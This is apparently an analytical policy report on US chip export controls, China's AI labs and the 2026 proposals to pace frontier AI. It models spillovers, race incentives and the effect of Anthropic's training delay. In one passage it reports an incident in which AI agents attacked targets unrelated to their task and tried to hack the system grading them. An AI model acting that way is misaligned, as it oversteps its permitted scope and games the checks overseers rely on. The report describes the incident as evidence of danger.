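| Low | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The middle value of *n* reflects the large compute gap between the blocs and the months by which Chinese models trail. The V4 report places V4 about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning, so the leading labs probably already know much of what DeepSeek discovers as it catches up. Distillation lowers *p* × *n* further.

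Secrecy among American labs is a reason to choose a higher value. The model treats the leading bloc's compute as a single pool, but OpenAI does not share its results with Anthropic or Google. A published Chinese result can help all three, so it may be worth more than a similar result that one American lab keeps to itself.

The earlier estimate of the leading bloc's gain from reallocated chips (8 days if *r* is 0.1 and 29 days if it is 0.4) can now include the lost Chinese research. With a replacement share *d* of 0.1, the net effect on the frontier is:

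| Spillover share | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.05 | 4 days sooner | 26 days sooner |
| *s* = 0.2 | 6 days later | 16 days sooner |
| *s* = 0.5 | 25 days later | 3 days later |

At the middle value of *s*, the controls speed up the frontier if *r* is above 0.18. The results for *r* are too uncertain to show whether the controls speed up the frontier or slow it down, but the effect is less than a month in every case.

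The table probably exaggerates the loss of Chinese research, because it assumes that half the chips produce half the discoveries. If the commenter's exponent of 0.43 is right, Chinese labs with half the chips would still make 74% as many discoveries, since they keep their researchers. Induced innovation would then have to make these discoveries about 35% more valuable to American labs to offset the loss. That is possible if scarcity pushes DeepSeek to find ways to save compute that every lab can use, but much less likely if DeepSeek has to spend its time adapting software to Huawei's chips.

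### Why efficient methods help the bloc with more chips

A published method that doubles what each chip can do adds more capacity to the bloc with more compute. Under Rhodium Group's ratio, the leading bloc has 6 units of compute for each Chinese unit. After the improvement, the blocs have the equivalent of 12 and 2, so the gap grows from 5 units to 10, although the ratio is still 6 to 1. American labs can use the extra capacity for larger models and more experiments, and Amodei expects them to, because a better model is worth so much that companies spend any savings on more training.

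The ratio itself grows if the method works better at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which a lab benefits from better algorithms only up to the limit set by its compute:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose a model's capability equals the quality of its algorithms multiplied by its training compute, and a new method raises algorithm quality from 1 to 4, but only for labs with a lot of compute. A lab with 6 units of compute goes from a capability of 6 to 24, while a lab with 1 unit stays at 1. Real methods are less one-sided, but the Transformer also helped labs with more compute more.

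Memory savings help each bloc in proportion to the hardware it has, and they are especially valuable now because HBM is scarce. V4.1-Flash needs a quarter as much HBM for its attention memory as the model it replaced. An American lab that achieved the same reduction could run more AI agents on its existing chips, including agents that work on its own research. Methods for slow links are an exception, because they help the bloc with slower links more.

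Smaller labs benefit more when the goal is to match an existing model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that better algorithms matter especially for models below the frontier, which can now match older models that are much larger. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with little compute will eventually catch up if the whole field shares at least some of its progress. DeepSeek's cheap models can therefore take customers from American companies while its published methods help those companies build better models.

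## The US response to DeepSeek in 2025: whether rivalry speeds up the leading labs

Chinese labs can also affect progress at the frontier by competing with American ones. If a close rival makes the leading labs spend more and release models sooner, controls that hold the rival back could slow that progress. But the controls could also speed it up if they convince both countries that they are in a race they must not lose.

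DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 tested whether rivalry speeds up the leading labs. R1 was a cheap model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, or working through a problem in steps before answering. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Share prices fell, wiping out $1 trillion in market value, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users*. President Trump called R1 "a wakeup call for our industries", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025).

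### What OpenAI did differently

On the evening of 27 January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that a new competitor was "invigorating" and that "we will pull up some releases", without naming them (The Hill, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*). Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) linked the release to the rivalry with China. But OpenAI had already planned most of the release, as the dates in reports by Engadget and BGR and in its own announcement (OpenAI, 2025) show.

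| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI previews o3-mini and promises it for around the end of January |
| 17 January 2025 | Altman says o3-mini is a couple of weeks away |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 23 January | Altman promises o3-mini to users of the free version of ChatGPT |
| 26 January | Altman promises Plus subscribers 100 o3-mini messages a day |
| 27 January | Share prices fall; Altman says OpenAI will bring releases forward |
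| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini, with 150 messages a day for Plus subscribers |

OpenAI kept to the release date it had set before R1. R1 may have influenced the decision to offer free access, since OpenAI's researchers had three days to study it before Altman promised that access. Only the additional 50 messages a day clearly came after the fall in share prices. Giving users more access doesn't advance the frontier, and may slow it slightly, because chips that are answering subscribers can't run experiments at the same time. OpenAI also advertised a 95% cut in its price per token since GPT-4, which dates from March 2023, but most of that cut came before R1.

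The larger o3 model is better evidence about the frontier. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI releases cheaper model in wake of DeepSeek*, OpenAI had said in 2024 that o3 would come shortly after o3-mini. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, which was not early. Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, had been using a version of o3 since 2 February. That tool may be one of the releases Altman meant, but OpenAI hadn't previously announced a date for it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI released it sooner than planned, or by how much.

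R1 had a clearer influence on OpenAI's openness. Answering questions on Reddit on 31 January, Altman said OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years and had been on the wrong side of history about sharing its technology, though changing this was not its highest priority (Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025)). OpenAI also credited R1 when it promised to show users more of its models' reasoning. In August 2025 it released two models that anyone could download. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek was only one reason for this greater openness, along with business customers' demand for open models and OpenAI's shrinking lead over its competitors in general. In any case, publishing models weaker than its best helps trailing labs more than it helps OpenAI.

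### What the largest investors had already planned

Four American companies announced a total of about $320 billion in capital spending for 2025, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them.

| Company | Date of announcement | Planned spending | Spending in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3 January | $80 billion (year to June 2025) | |
| Meta | 24 January | Up to $65 billion | $39 billion |
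| Alphabet (Google) | 4 February | $75 billion | $52.5 billion |
| Amazon | 6 February | About $100 billion | About $83 billion |

Microsoft announced its spending plan more than two weeks before R1's release, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says AI is ‘the electricity of our age’* (2025). Meta announced its plan four days after the release, before share prices fell. On 29 January, after the fall, Meta (2025) still gave investors a range of $60 billion to $65 billion, so it had not raised its plan in response. Amazon announced its figure after share prices fell, but Siegler notes that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted an increase the previous October.

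For the remaining company, Alphabet, analysts had expected spending of about $60 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek Fails to Deter $325 Billion Gamble of the Century* (2025), and the company announced $15 billion more. If Alphabet added the whole $15 billion because of DeepSeek, the four companies would have spent about 5% more than otherwise. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the chips in it at the end of the year were new, and 5% more new chips would mean about 3% more compute. At the growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that would bring the frontier forward by about 13 days. This estimate is generous, because Alphabet may already have planned to spend more than analysts expected, and when chip factories are already full, more money mostly raises prices.

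R1 is also an imperfect test of rivalry's effect, because it showed investors both that a Chinese lab was closer than they had thought, which was a reason to spend more, and that a good model cost less to make, which might be a reason to spend less. One analyst said that R1 could make Meta's spending look "bloated, not visionary" (Fortune, 2025). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thought it was too early to know what R1 meant for infrastructure, according to the transcript in Steiner (2025), *Zuckerberg says he's focused on growing Facebook's 'cultural influence'*. He still expected heavy investment to be an advantage, because Meta has billions of users to serve and reasoning models give better answers with more compute. Jassy and Alphabet's Sundar Pichai (quoted in To Vima) both argued that cheaper AI would lead companies to use much more of it. That argument justifies high spending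 whether the cheaper model comes from a Chinese lab or an American one.

The largest announcement of that month, the Stargate project, had nothing to do with R1. Altman, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank presented it at the White House on 21 January, one day after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) promised $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it immediately, and said this would "secure American leadership in AI". Funding on that scale takes longer than a day to arrange. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said ten buildings in Abilene, Texas, were already under construction (ENR), and S&P Global (2025) reports that the first $100 billion was said to include projects already under way.

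### China as an argument in Washington

The political response came later and has lasted longer. On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 measures. The same day, Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits for large data centres through shorter environmental reviews and access to federal land. A large data centre takes a year or more to build once permitted, so the order can have added little to the compute that labs used in 2026. It could matter more in later years, since some companies already have chips they don't have the power to run.

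The plan also called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls. In March, Anthropic had recommended both tighter controls and 50 gigawatts of new power capacity by 2027, according to Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. Promoting American AI and restricting China's are parts of the same policy, so it is hard to say whether the controls caused the faster building programme. The same fear of losing to China would have produced both.

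Competition with China also became a standard argument against regulating AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. His examples from 2025 include Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI's submissions to the government in March, which described a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters said the country needed to win the race. The Senate removed the ban in July by a vote of 99 to 1. In December Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

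This argument predates R1, though R1 gave it new force. On 3 January 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited competition from China in a post that also warned against "heavy-handed regulations" (GeekWire). Companies benefit from the argument whether or not they believe it, so their submissions are much better evidence of what they think persuades politicians than of why they build data centres.

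The argument may not have sped up the leading labs. Abiri thinks well-designed rules often help companies by clarifying their legal position, in which case dropping them gains nothing. He also argues that speed gives no lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Treating AI as a national contest has also sometimes held American labs back, as when the June 2026 directive on foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models.

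### What models of races predict

*Racing with Uncertainty*, by Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1987), models two competitors racing for a patent. Each needs several advances to win and can't be sure how soon its research will produce the next one. Both work harder when the gap between them is small, because one more advance could decide the race. They work less when the gap is large, because the follower is unlikely to catch up. The leader always works harder than the follower.

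A simpler contest model, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, shows how the controls could push effort in either direction. Two labs compete for a prize worth *V* to each of them. The leader spends *x* and the follower *y*, but the leader gets *q* times as much out of each dollar, so it wins with probability *qx* / (*qx* + *y*). If each lab chooses the spending that gives it the highest expected profit, both spend the same amount:

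effort = *V* × *q* / (1 + *q*)²

| Leader's advantage *q* | Effort of each lab | Rise in *V* that would restore the effort at *q* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 *V* | |
| 2 | 0.22 *V* | 0% |
| 3 | 0.19 *V* | 19% |
| 6 | 0.12 *V* | 81% |

Controls that deprive the follower of chips raise *q*, which lets the leader slow down. But a hostile policy may also persuade both sides that the winner will dominate the loser, which raises *V*. If the controls increase the American advantage from 2 to 3, the leader slows down unless the prize seems at least 19% more valuable than before.

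The prediction changes again with more than two labs. Two equal American labs with no Chinese competitor would each spend a quarter of *V*. If a Chinese lab of equal strength joins them, each of the three spends two ninths of *V*, or 11% less, because each has a smaller chance of winning. Taking chips from the Chinese lab would therefore make the American labs spend more. If the Chinese lab gets no more than half as much out of each dollar as the American ones, its best choice is not to compete for first place, and its presence doesn't change what the American labs spend.

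In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues found a similar reversal among British companies. Innovation, measured by patents and how often later patents cited them, rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Evenly matched companies innovate to escape the competition, but a company that is behind has less reason to catch up if fierce competition would take away the profits from doing so. American AI labs already compete intensely, and nobody knows whether more competition would make them innovate more or less.

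These models all treat effort as money or work, but a lab can also go faster by being less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this. Each team chooses a level of caution *c* between 0 and 1. More caution makes a team slower, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *c*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *h* if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. The hostility *h* measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

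Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ, measured in units of the progress that full caution would cost. The follower can overtake only by choosing a caution below *c* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of at most *c* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *c*(1 − *h*). The leader can therefore afford to be careful up to the point where the two are equal:

*c* = Δ / *h*, up to a maximum of 1

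The leader is more careful when its lead is larger and less careful when hostility is higher. In an invented example, full caution would take 12 months, the lead is 7 months and hostility is 0.7, so the leader spends 10 months on safety. If controls lengthen the lead to 9 months and hostility stays the same, the leader spends the full 12 months on safety, and frontier AI arrives two months later. But if the controls also raise hostility to 1, the leader spends only 9 months on safety, and frontier AI arrives a month sooner than it would have without controls.

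The race models assume that one competitor wins everything and the race then ends, which fits AI badly. Labs sell every model they make and then train the next one. However, officials who expect the first country with human-level AI to gain a decisive advantage do think the race has a single finish, and their beliefs determine *V* and *h*, at least in Washington.

### Closer rivals at home

In September 2026 OpenAI led Anthropic by about seven weeks, while Chinese models have trailed the frontier by seven months on average. If a lab's effort depends on how close its nearest competitor is, Altman has more reason to worry about Anthropic and Google than about DeepSeek, and setting DeepSeek back another few months should have little effect on OpenAI's effort.

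The companies' own explanations for their spending fit this. Del Rey (2025), in *Amazon’s profit is suddenly going through the roof*, describes Amazon's $100 billion as a way to fight Google and Microsoft. *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* reports that Amazon's finance chief attributed the spending to customers' demand for AI services. A year later, after falling behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion in 2026, about twice its plan for 2025 (Goldman (2026)). Alphabet planned almost $185 billion and Amazon $200 billion, according to Angelo (2026), *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors*. Companies have the most reason to be accurate about their spending on investor calls, since shareholders can sue over misleading statements, even if chief executives might prefer to talk to shareholders about customers and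 to politicians about China.

Chinese competition plays some part in these decisions. Zuckerberg told investors that there would be one global standard for open-source AI, that it should be American, and that the news about DeepSeek had strengthened Meta's conviction on this. Meta gave away its Llama models, so a free Chinese model competed more directly with Meta than with OpenAI. Cheap Chinese models also put pressure on prices everywhere, and a lab that earns less per answer needs a better model to stay profitable.

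The timing of progress also suggests that R1 did not play a large role. Epoch AI's index began rising faster with the first reasoning models in September 2024, four months before R1. If DeepSeek had made the American labs hurry, progress should have accelerated again during 2025, but labs learning to use a new technique could also have caused that. The effect of rivalry is even harder to isolate in 2026, because the labs' fast-growing use of AI agents in research would hide it.

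### Did the controls start the contest?

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay, argues that the controls turned commercial competition into a national one. In its account, the Biden administration combined two ideas. AI safety researchers had proposed controlling AI by controlling compute, originally to prevent misuse by anyone. Officials around the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, were looking for technologies that other countries depend on and that the United States could withhold. The resulting policy was directed at China alone. The essay argues that because Washington treated China as a dangerous rival in a race to human-level AI, Beijing concluded that the United States wanted to hold it down, and the "arms race" became a self-fulfilling prophecy.

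There is good evidence that China reacted to the controls. Its companies turned to domestic chips, and Beijing restricted exports of gallium and other metals. But these reactions mostly affect Chinese chips and materials. Whether the controls sped up American labs matters much more for the frontier, and the essay offers less evidence on that question.

The AI rivalry between the United States and China appears to have started before the export controls. In 2017, five years before the controls, Dario Amodei warned that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The Chinese government published a plan that same year to lead the world in AI by 2030. The first restrictions on Huawei came in 2019. When the controls began in October 2022, both governments already saw AI as a source of national power, so the controls are at least as much a result of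 that view as a cause of it.

The controls may still have intensified a contest they didn't start. They were the first American measure to treat all of Chinese AI as a threat, including companies with no military connection. They also gave Chinese leaders a concrete grievance and made American leaders responsible for defending a lead, so every good Chinese model now looks like a policy failure. R1 would have surprised people less without the controls, because nobody would have thought DeepSeek was short of chips.

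With all the chips it wanted, DeepSeek might have released a better model than R1 and caused more alarm. The controls could have made Washington more hostile even if Washington would have been just as worried without them.

### What could separate the causes

The November 2026 rule on rented chips is a better test than R1 of whether rivalry with China drives US spending, because it weakens Chinese labs without also showing that AI is cheaper. The four large investors will announce their 2027 spending plans in January and February. If their spending depends on how close Chinese labs are, they should plan to spend less than customer demand would justify. If it depends on rivalry among US companies, the rule should make no difference, except that some companies may take over chips that Chinese tenants stop renting.

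Release dates could also help. OpenAI often names a date in advance, so researchers could measure how many days labs bring releases forward after a strong Chinese model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. They could then compare this with the change after a strong American model. They would need many releases, since one early launch can have many causes. Internal budgets from before and after 20 January 2025 would be better evidence than either, but only the companies have them.

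Without such evidence, the figures support only a range. Alphabet's surprise raised the four companies' spending by 5%. If that is the whole effect of rivalry with China, and it persists long enough to apply to all their compute, then controls that made the rivalry stronger or weaker by half would raise or lower the leading bloc's compute by 2.5%, and the frontier would arrive about 10 days sooner or later. The half is a guess, and a generous one given how little the companies changed in early 2025. The direction is unknown because it depends on whether the controls have done more to widen the gap with China or to raise the stakes of the rivalry.

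Politics could have a much larger effect than investment. If fear of China stopped Congress from requiring three months of safety tests before each release, the public would get every new model three months sooner, which is nine times the estimated effect of spending. The controls would account for at most part of that, and they might even have the opposite effect, because a politician who believes they have given the United States a comfortable lead has one less reason to vote against the tests.

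## The 2026 pacing proposals: using a lead to slow down

The controls could also lengthen America's lead over China, and American labs or their government could choose to use that lead to slow frontier development. The best-known advocate of this idea is Dario Amodei, who also wants tighter chip controls.

### A lead as time for safety work

Amodei made the argument in early 2025, shortly after the release of R1, in an interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk. He thought that if the United States and China were level, both would keep pushing ahead because AI has so much economic and military value. He agreed with opponents of AI safety laws that if America slowed itself down, China would overtake it. His solution was a larger lead. American labs could get one by going faster, but that would leave them less time to be careful, whereas export controls lengthen the lead by holding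 China back. With a two-year lead, American labs could perhaps spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead. Amodei admitted that the plan might be futile.

He also told people who wanted a pause that they first needed much stronger evidence of danger. By July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies were worried enough to sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

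In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explained that two developments had changed his mind by September. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them.

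Under Amodei's definition of pacing, labs continue to train models but take enough time to align them (make them reliably do what their developers intend) and to add safeguards, and outside evaluators check the result. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan has three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
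- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei described the third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on China.

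### How much of a lead a pause uses up

Suppose the best American models are *L* months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If American labs pause for *P* months and Chinese labs keep their speed, the lead falls to

*L* − *P*

In Amodei's example, a lead falls from 24 months to 18. A six-week pause (about 1.4 months) would reduce a nine-month lead to 7.6 months. Slowing down has the same effect as pausing if it gives up the same amount of progress, so a year at half speed uses up six months of lead.

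The "extra year or two" that Amodei wants is harder to fit within the American lead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and strict enforcement of the controls might add four to nine. With the resulting lead of 11 to 16 months, American labs that paused for a year would be between one month behind and four months ahead. A two-year pause would put China 8 to 13 months ahead.

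Chinese labs might not keep their speed, however, because they learn from American models through distillation and published research. Let *c* be the fraction of Chinese progress that depends on new American results. During an American pause, Chinese labs then advance at only 1 − *c* times their usual speed, and the lead falls to

*L* − (1 − *c*) × *P*

| Pause, starting from a nine-month lead | Lead if *c* = 0 | Lead if *c* = 0.5 | Lead if *c* = 1 |
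|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 7.6 months | 8.3 months | 9 months |
| Six months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| One year | China 3 months ahead | 3 months | 9 months |

If Chinese labs could only copy, the United States could pause without losing any of its lead. For a short pause, though, *c* is probably close to 0, because a lab nine months behind still has nine months of American results to learn from and runs out only as it catches up.

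Unlike holding back training, holding back releases doesn't slow the frontier, which includes unreleased models. If an American lab keeps training but releases nothing, its lead grows, because it keeps improving its models while Chinese labs get no new one from it to distil.

Both formulas assume that American labs normally advance at the same speed as Chinese ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If American labs moved twice as fast as Chinese ones, they could pause half the time without losing any of their lead. The controls could contribute to such a difference, because AI agents that do research need a lot of compute. But Chinese labs use AI in their research too, so the true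 difference is probably smaller.

### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next generation of models in November 2026. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, and longer if its safety work had not progressed enough by then. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wants the time mainly to secure the models' weights (their parameters) and to align the models better.

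Better security could protect the American lead. If a Chinese lab stole the weights of the best American model, the lead would almost disappear at once. A six-week pause to improve security would reduce a nine-month lead to 7.6 months. If the pause ruled out theft, the expected lead would still be larger than without it, as long as the chance of theft would otherwise have been more than about 15%. Six weeks of work can't rule out theft completely, so the real threshold is higher.

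Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders of its capabilities work, to alignment, security and safeguards, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Anthropic's other new commitment is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is an experiment, and Amodei may lengthen it later. He proposes that a federal law require 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of pressure from investors, who want new models quickly. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement.

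Critics who fear a catastrophe find this far too little. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Amodei's offer to slowing down to about 85.

### Why a six-week delay postpones so little

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay, but does not suggest that the true figure is close to six weeks.

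The main reason is that research continues while pretraining is delayed. Anthropic's staff can still test new methods, collect data and improve existing models, and they can run experiments on the chips reserved for the training run. The run that starts in January can use everything the company has learned since November, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. The main loss is the help that the new model would have given Anthropic's researchers during the delay.

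A simple calculation shows how this could produce such a small number. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the old one. Getting it 42 days later would then mean losing 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of progress. The 6% is an illustration, and the loss would be larger if the new model sped up research much more. Transferring 100 staff could also slow Anthropic more than the training delay, since Lifland's estimate assumes that research and development continues.

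Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply again to each new model. Lifland estimates the effect on two milestones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
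|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 months later | 126 days later |
| 90 days | About 2 months later | About 5 months later | |

Lifland gives ranges for a wait of 60 to 90 days. In the table, the lower end of each range is listed under 60 days and the upper end under 90. All these figures are for the case where the waiting period applies the whole time that AI is taking over AI research.

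Repeated waits delay progress by less than their combined length. Häggström assumes that Anthropic's models will reach a critical level of capability after six more generations. If all research stopped for 14 days each generation, the total delay would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock put it at 37 days, less than half of that, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he hopes for.

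The estimates agree partly because they come from the same model, which forecasts a kind of research that hardly exists yet. Lifland stresses that the figures are medians of wide distributions. But whatever the exact figures, a lab that delays one activity and continues the others loses much less time than the length of the delay.

### Did the controls cause the delay?

The announcement came less than two weeks after the November rule on rented chips took effect, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection. Amodei gives only safety reasons, and says no security incident or credible fear of one prompted the decision. Anthropic had meant to start pretraining in November, so the decision to wait may predate the rule. The company had also temporarily changed its pace before, as Fortune (2026) reported in early September.

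The calls for pacing came in the summer of 2026, when Chinese labs seemed to be catching up. New evidence of danger explains that timing better than a longer lead over China, which should have prompted the calls when China was far behind. Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so he was judging the wait by how much ground Anthropic could lose to OpenAI and Google.

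The lead over China was also already long enough to absorb a six-week delay easily, even without the extra months that the November rule might add. The controls in place since 2022 are more likely than that rule to have had some influence. If Chinese labs had been able to buy all the chips they wanted, they might be level with American ones. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he would then have had a strong reason not to wait. But nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done then, and with only two or three days of delay, there is little to attribute to the controls anyway.

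Export controls could have a much larger effect on the frontier if American labs used their lead the way Amodei suggested in 2025. In his example, labs with a 24-month lead use six months of it, or a quarter, for safety. Strict enforcement might add four to nine months to the lead, and a quarter of that is one to just over two months. Frontier models would then arrive that much later, a larger change than the one to four weeks that American labs may have gained from redirected chips. This requires all the leading American labs to wait, and so far only one has announced such a delay.

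### A lead over China does not help against American rivals

Anthropic could be years ahead of every Chinese lab and still lose customers to OpenAI during a pause. For the same reason, a pause by one company may do nothing to the frontier. With OpenAI about seven weeks ahead of Anthropic, as in September 2026:

- A six-week pause by Anthropic alone would leave the frontier unchanged, because OpenAI's models are already better.
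- A six-week pause by OpenAI alone would delay the frontier by six weeks.
- A six-month pause by OpenAI alone would delay the frontier by only about seven weeks, because Anthropic would then take the lead.

A company that pauses alone can therefore delay the frontier by at most its lead over the next company. Other labs show little sign of waiting. One day before Amodei's announcement, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models' performance.

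Amodei replies that a single law can bind all American companies, but not China. He told ChinaTalk that this was the great advantage of dealing with domestic competitors. His November essay proposes such a law, which would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and waiting periods, and would also pace frontier development as a whole. If Congress passed such a law, no American lab would fall behind another by obeying it, and the lead over China would determine how strict it could be. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay.

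Congress has not passed one, however, and the September essay acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit for AI standards, told Fortune that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing across all labs instead of occasional decisions by a single lab.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that Amodei is the right person to design a slowdown. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but that each proposal also benefits Anthropic and that the company would abandon any that conflicted with its interests. He points out that supervisors embedded in banks have influence because the government requires them. Amodei's November proposals partly answer this objection, since they would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block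 dangerous models. Karpf's suspicion applies more to the voluntary steps, which Anthropic can drop at any time.

### A government that is ahead may prefer to press on

A longer lead makes slowing down easier, but it does not make a government want to. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted labs to be accountable for what they build, but he too stressed staying ahead of China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters for both men's remarks. In Britain, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took a similar view of Amodei's plan and praised President Trump's instincts on the subject.

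Amodei's supporters can answer that a larger lead should calm these fears. According to Mowshowitz, the November essay argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That may persuade some members of Congress. But a politician who sees AI as a contest for world power can always find a reason to want a longer lead, and the controls have not yet produced a lead that Washington considers long enough to use for slowing down.

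In a paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic urged policymakers to tighten the controls and lock in the American lead before the opportunity passes. That goal conflicts with using the lead to slow down, because slowing down shortens the lead. Amodei's position is consistent if he wants to build a long lead and use only part of it, as in his 2025 example. It is harder to defend if every month of lead matters for national survival.

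### Controls against cooperation

Lifland and his colleagues think it would take many years to make the risks very small. No plausible lead would last that long, so a slowdown of that length would need China's agreement. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. They would continue development only if the talks failed, going as slowly as possible without losing to China while trying to slow China down. Amodei wants to restrict China and negotiate with it at the same time.

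China's response to his September essay suggests that this will be difficult. Stan quotes the commerce ministry as calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The quotation may actually come from the foreign ministry, since ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) and The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) both attribute that day's official response to it. The Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

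Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan cites, made the more substantial criticism. Xiang said that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, but asks for restrictions on chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead. Chinese leaders who believe this have little reason to agree to a slowdown, because it would preserve the American lead and they could not be sure that Washington would ever lift the controls in return.

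Still, the two governments have talked while the controls were in force. Axios reported later in September that they had agreed on an AI dialogue, and in his second essay Amodei welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other. These agreements came only days after the Chinese criticism, so the official anger did not stop diplomacy. But a hotline is a much smaller commitment than a slowdown, because it does not require either side to give up progress or inspect the other's data centres. The talks also began before the November rule.

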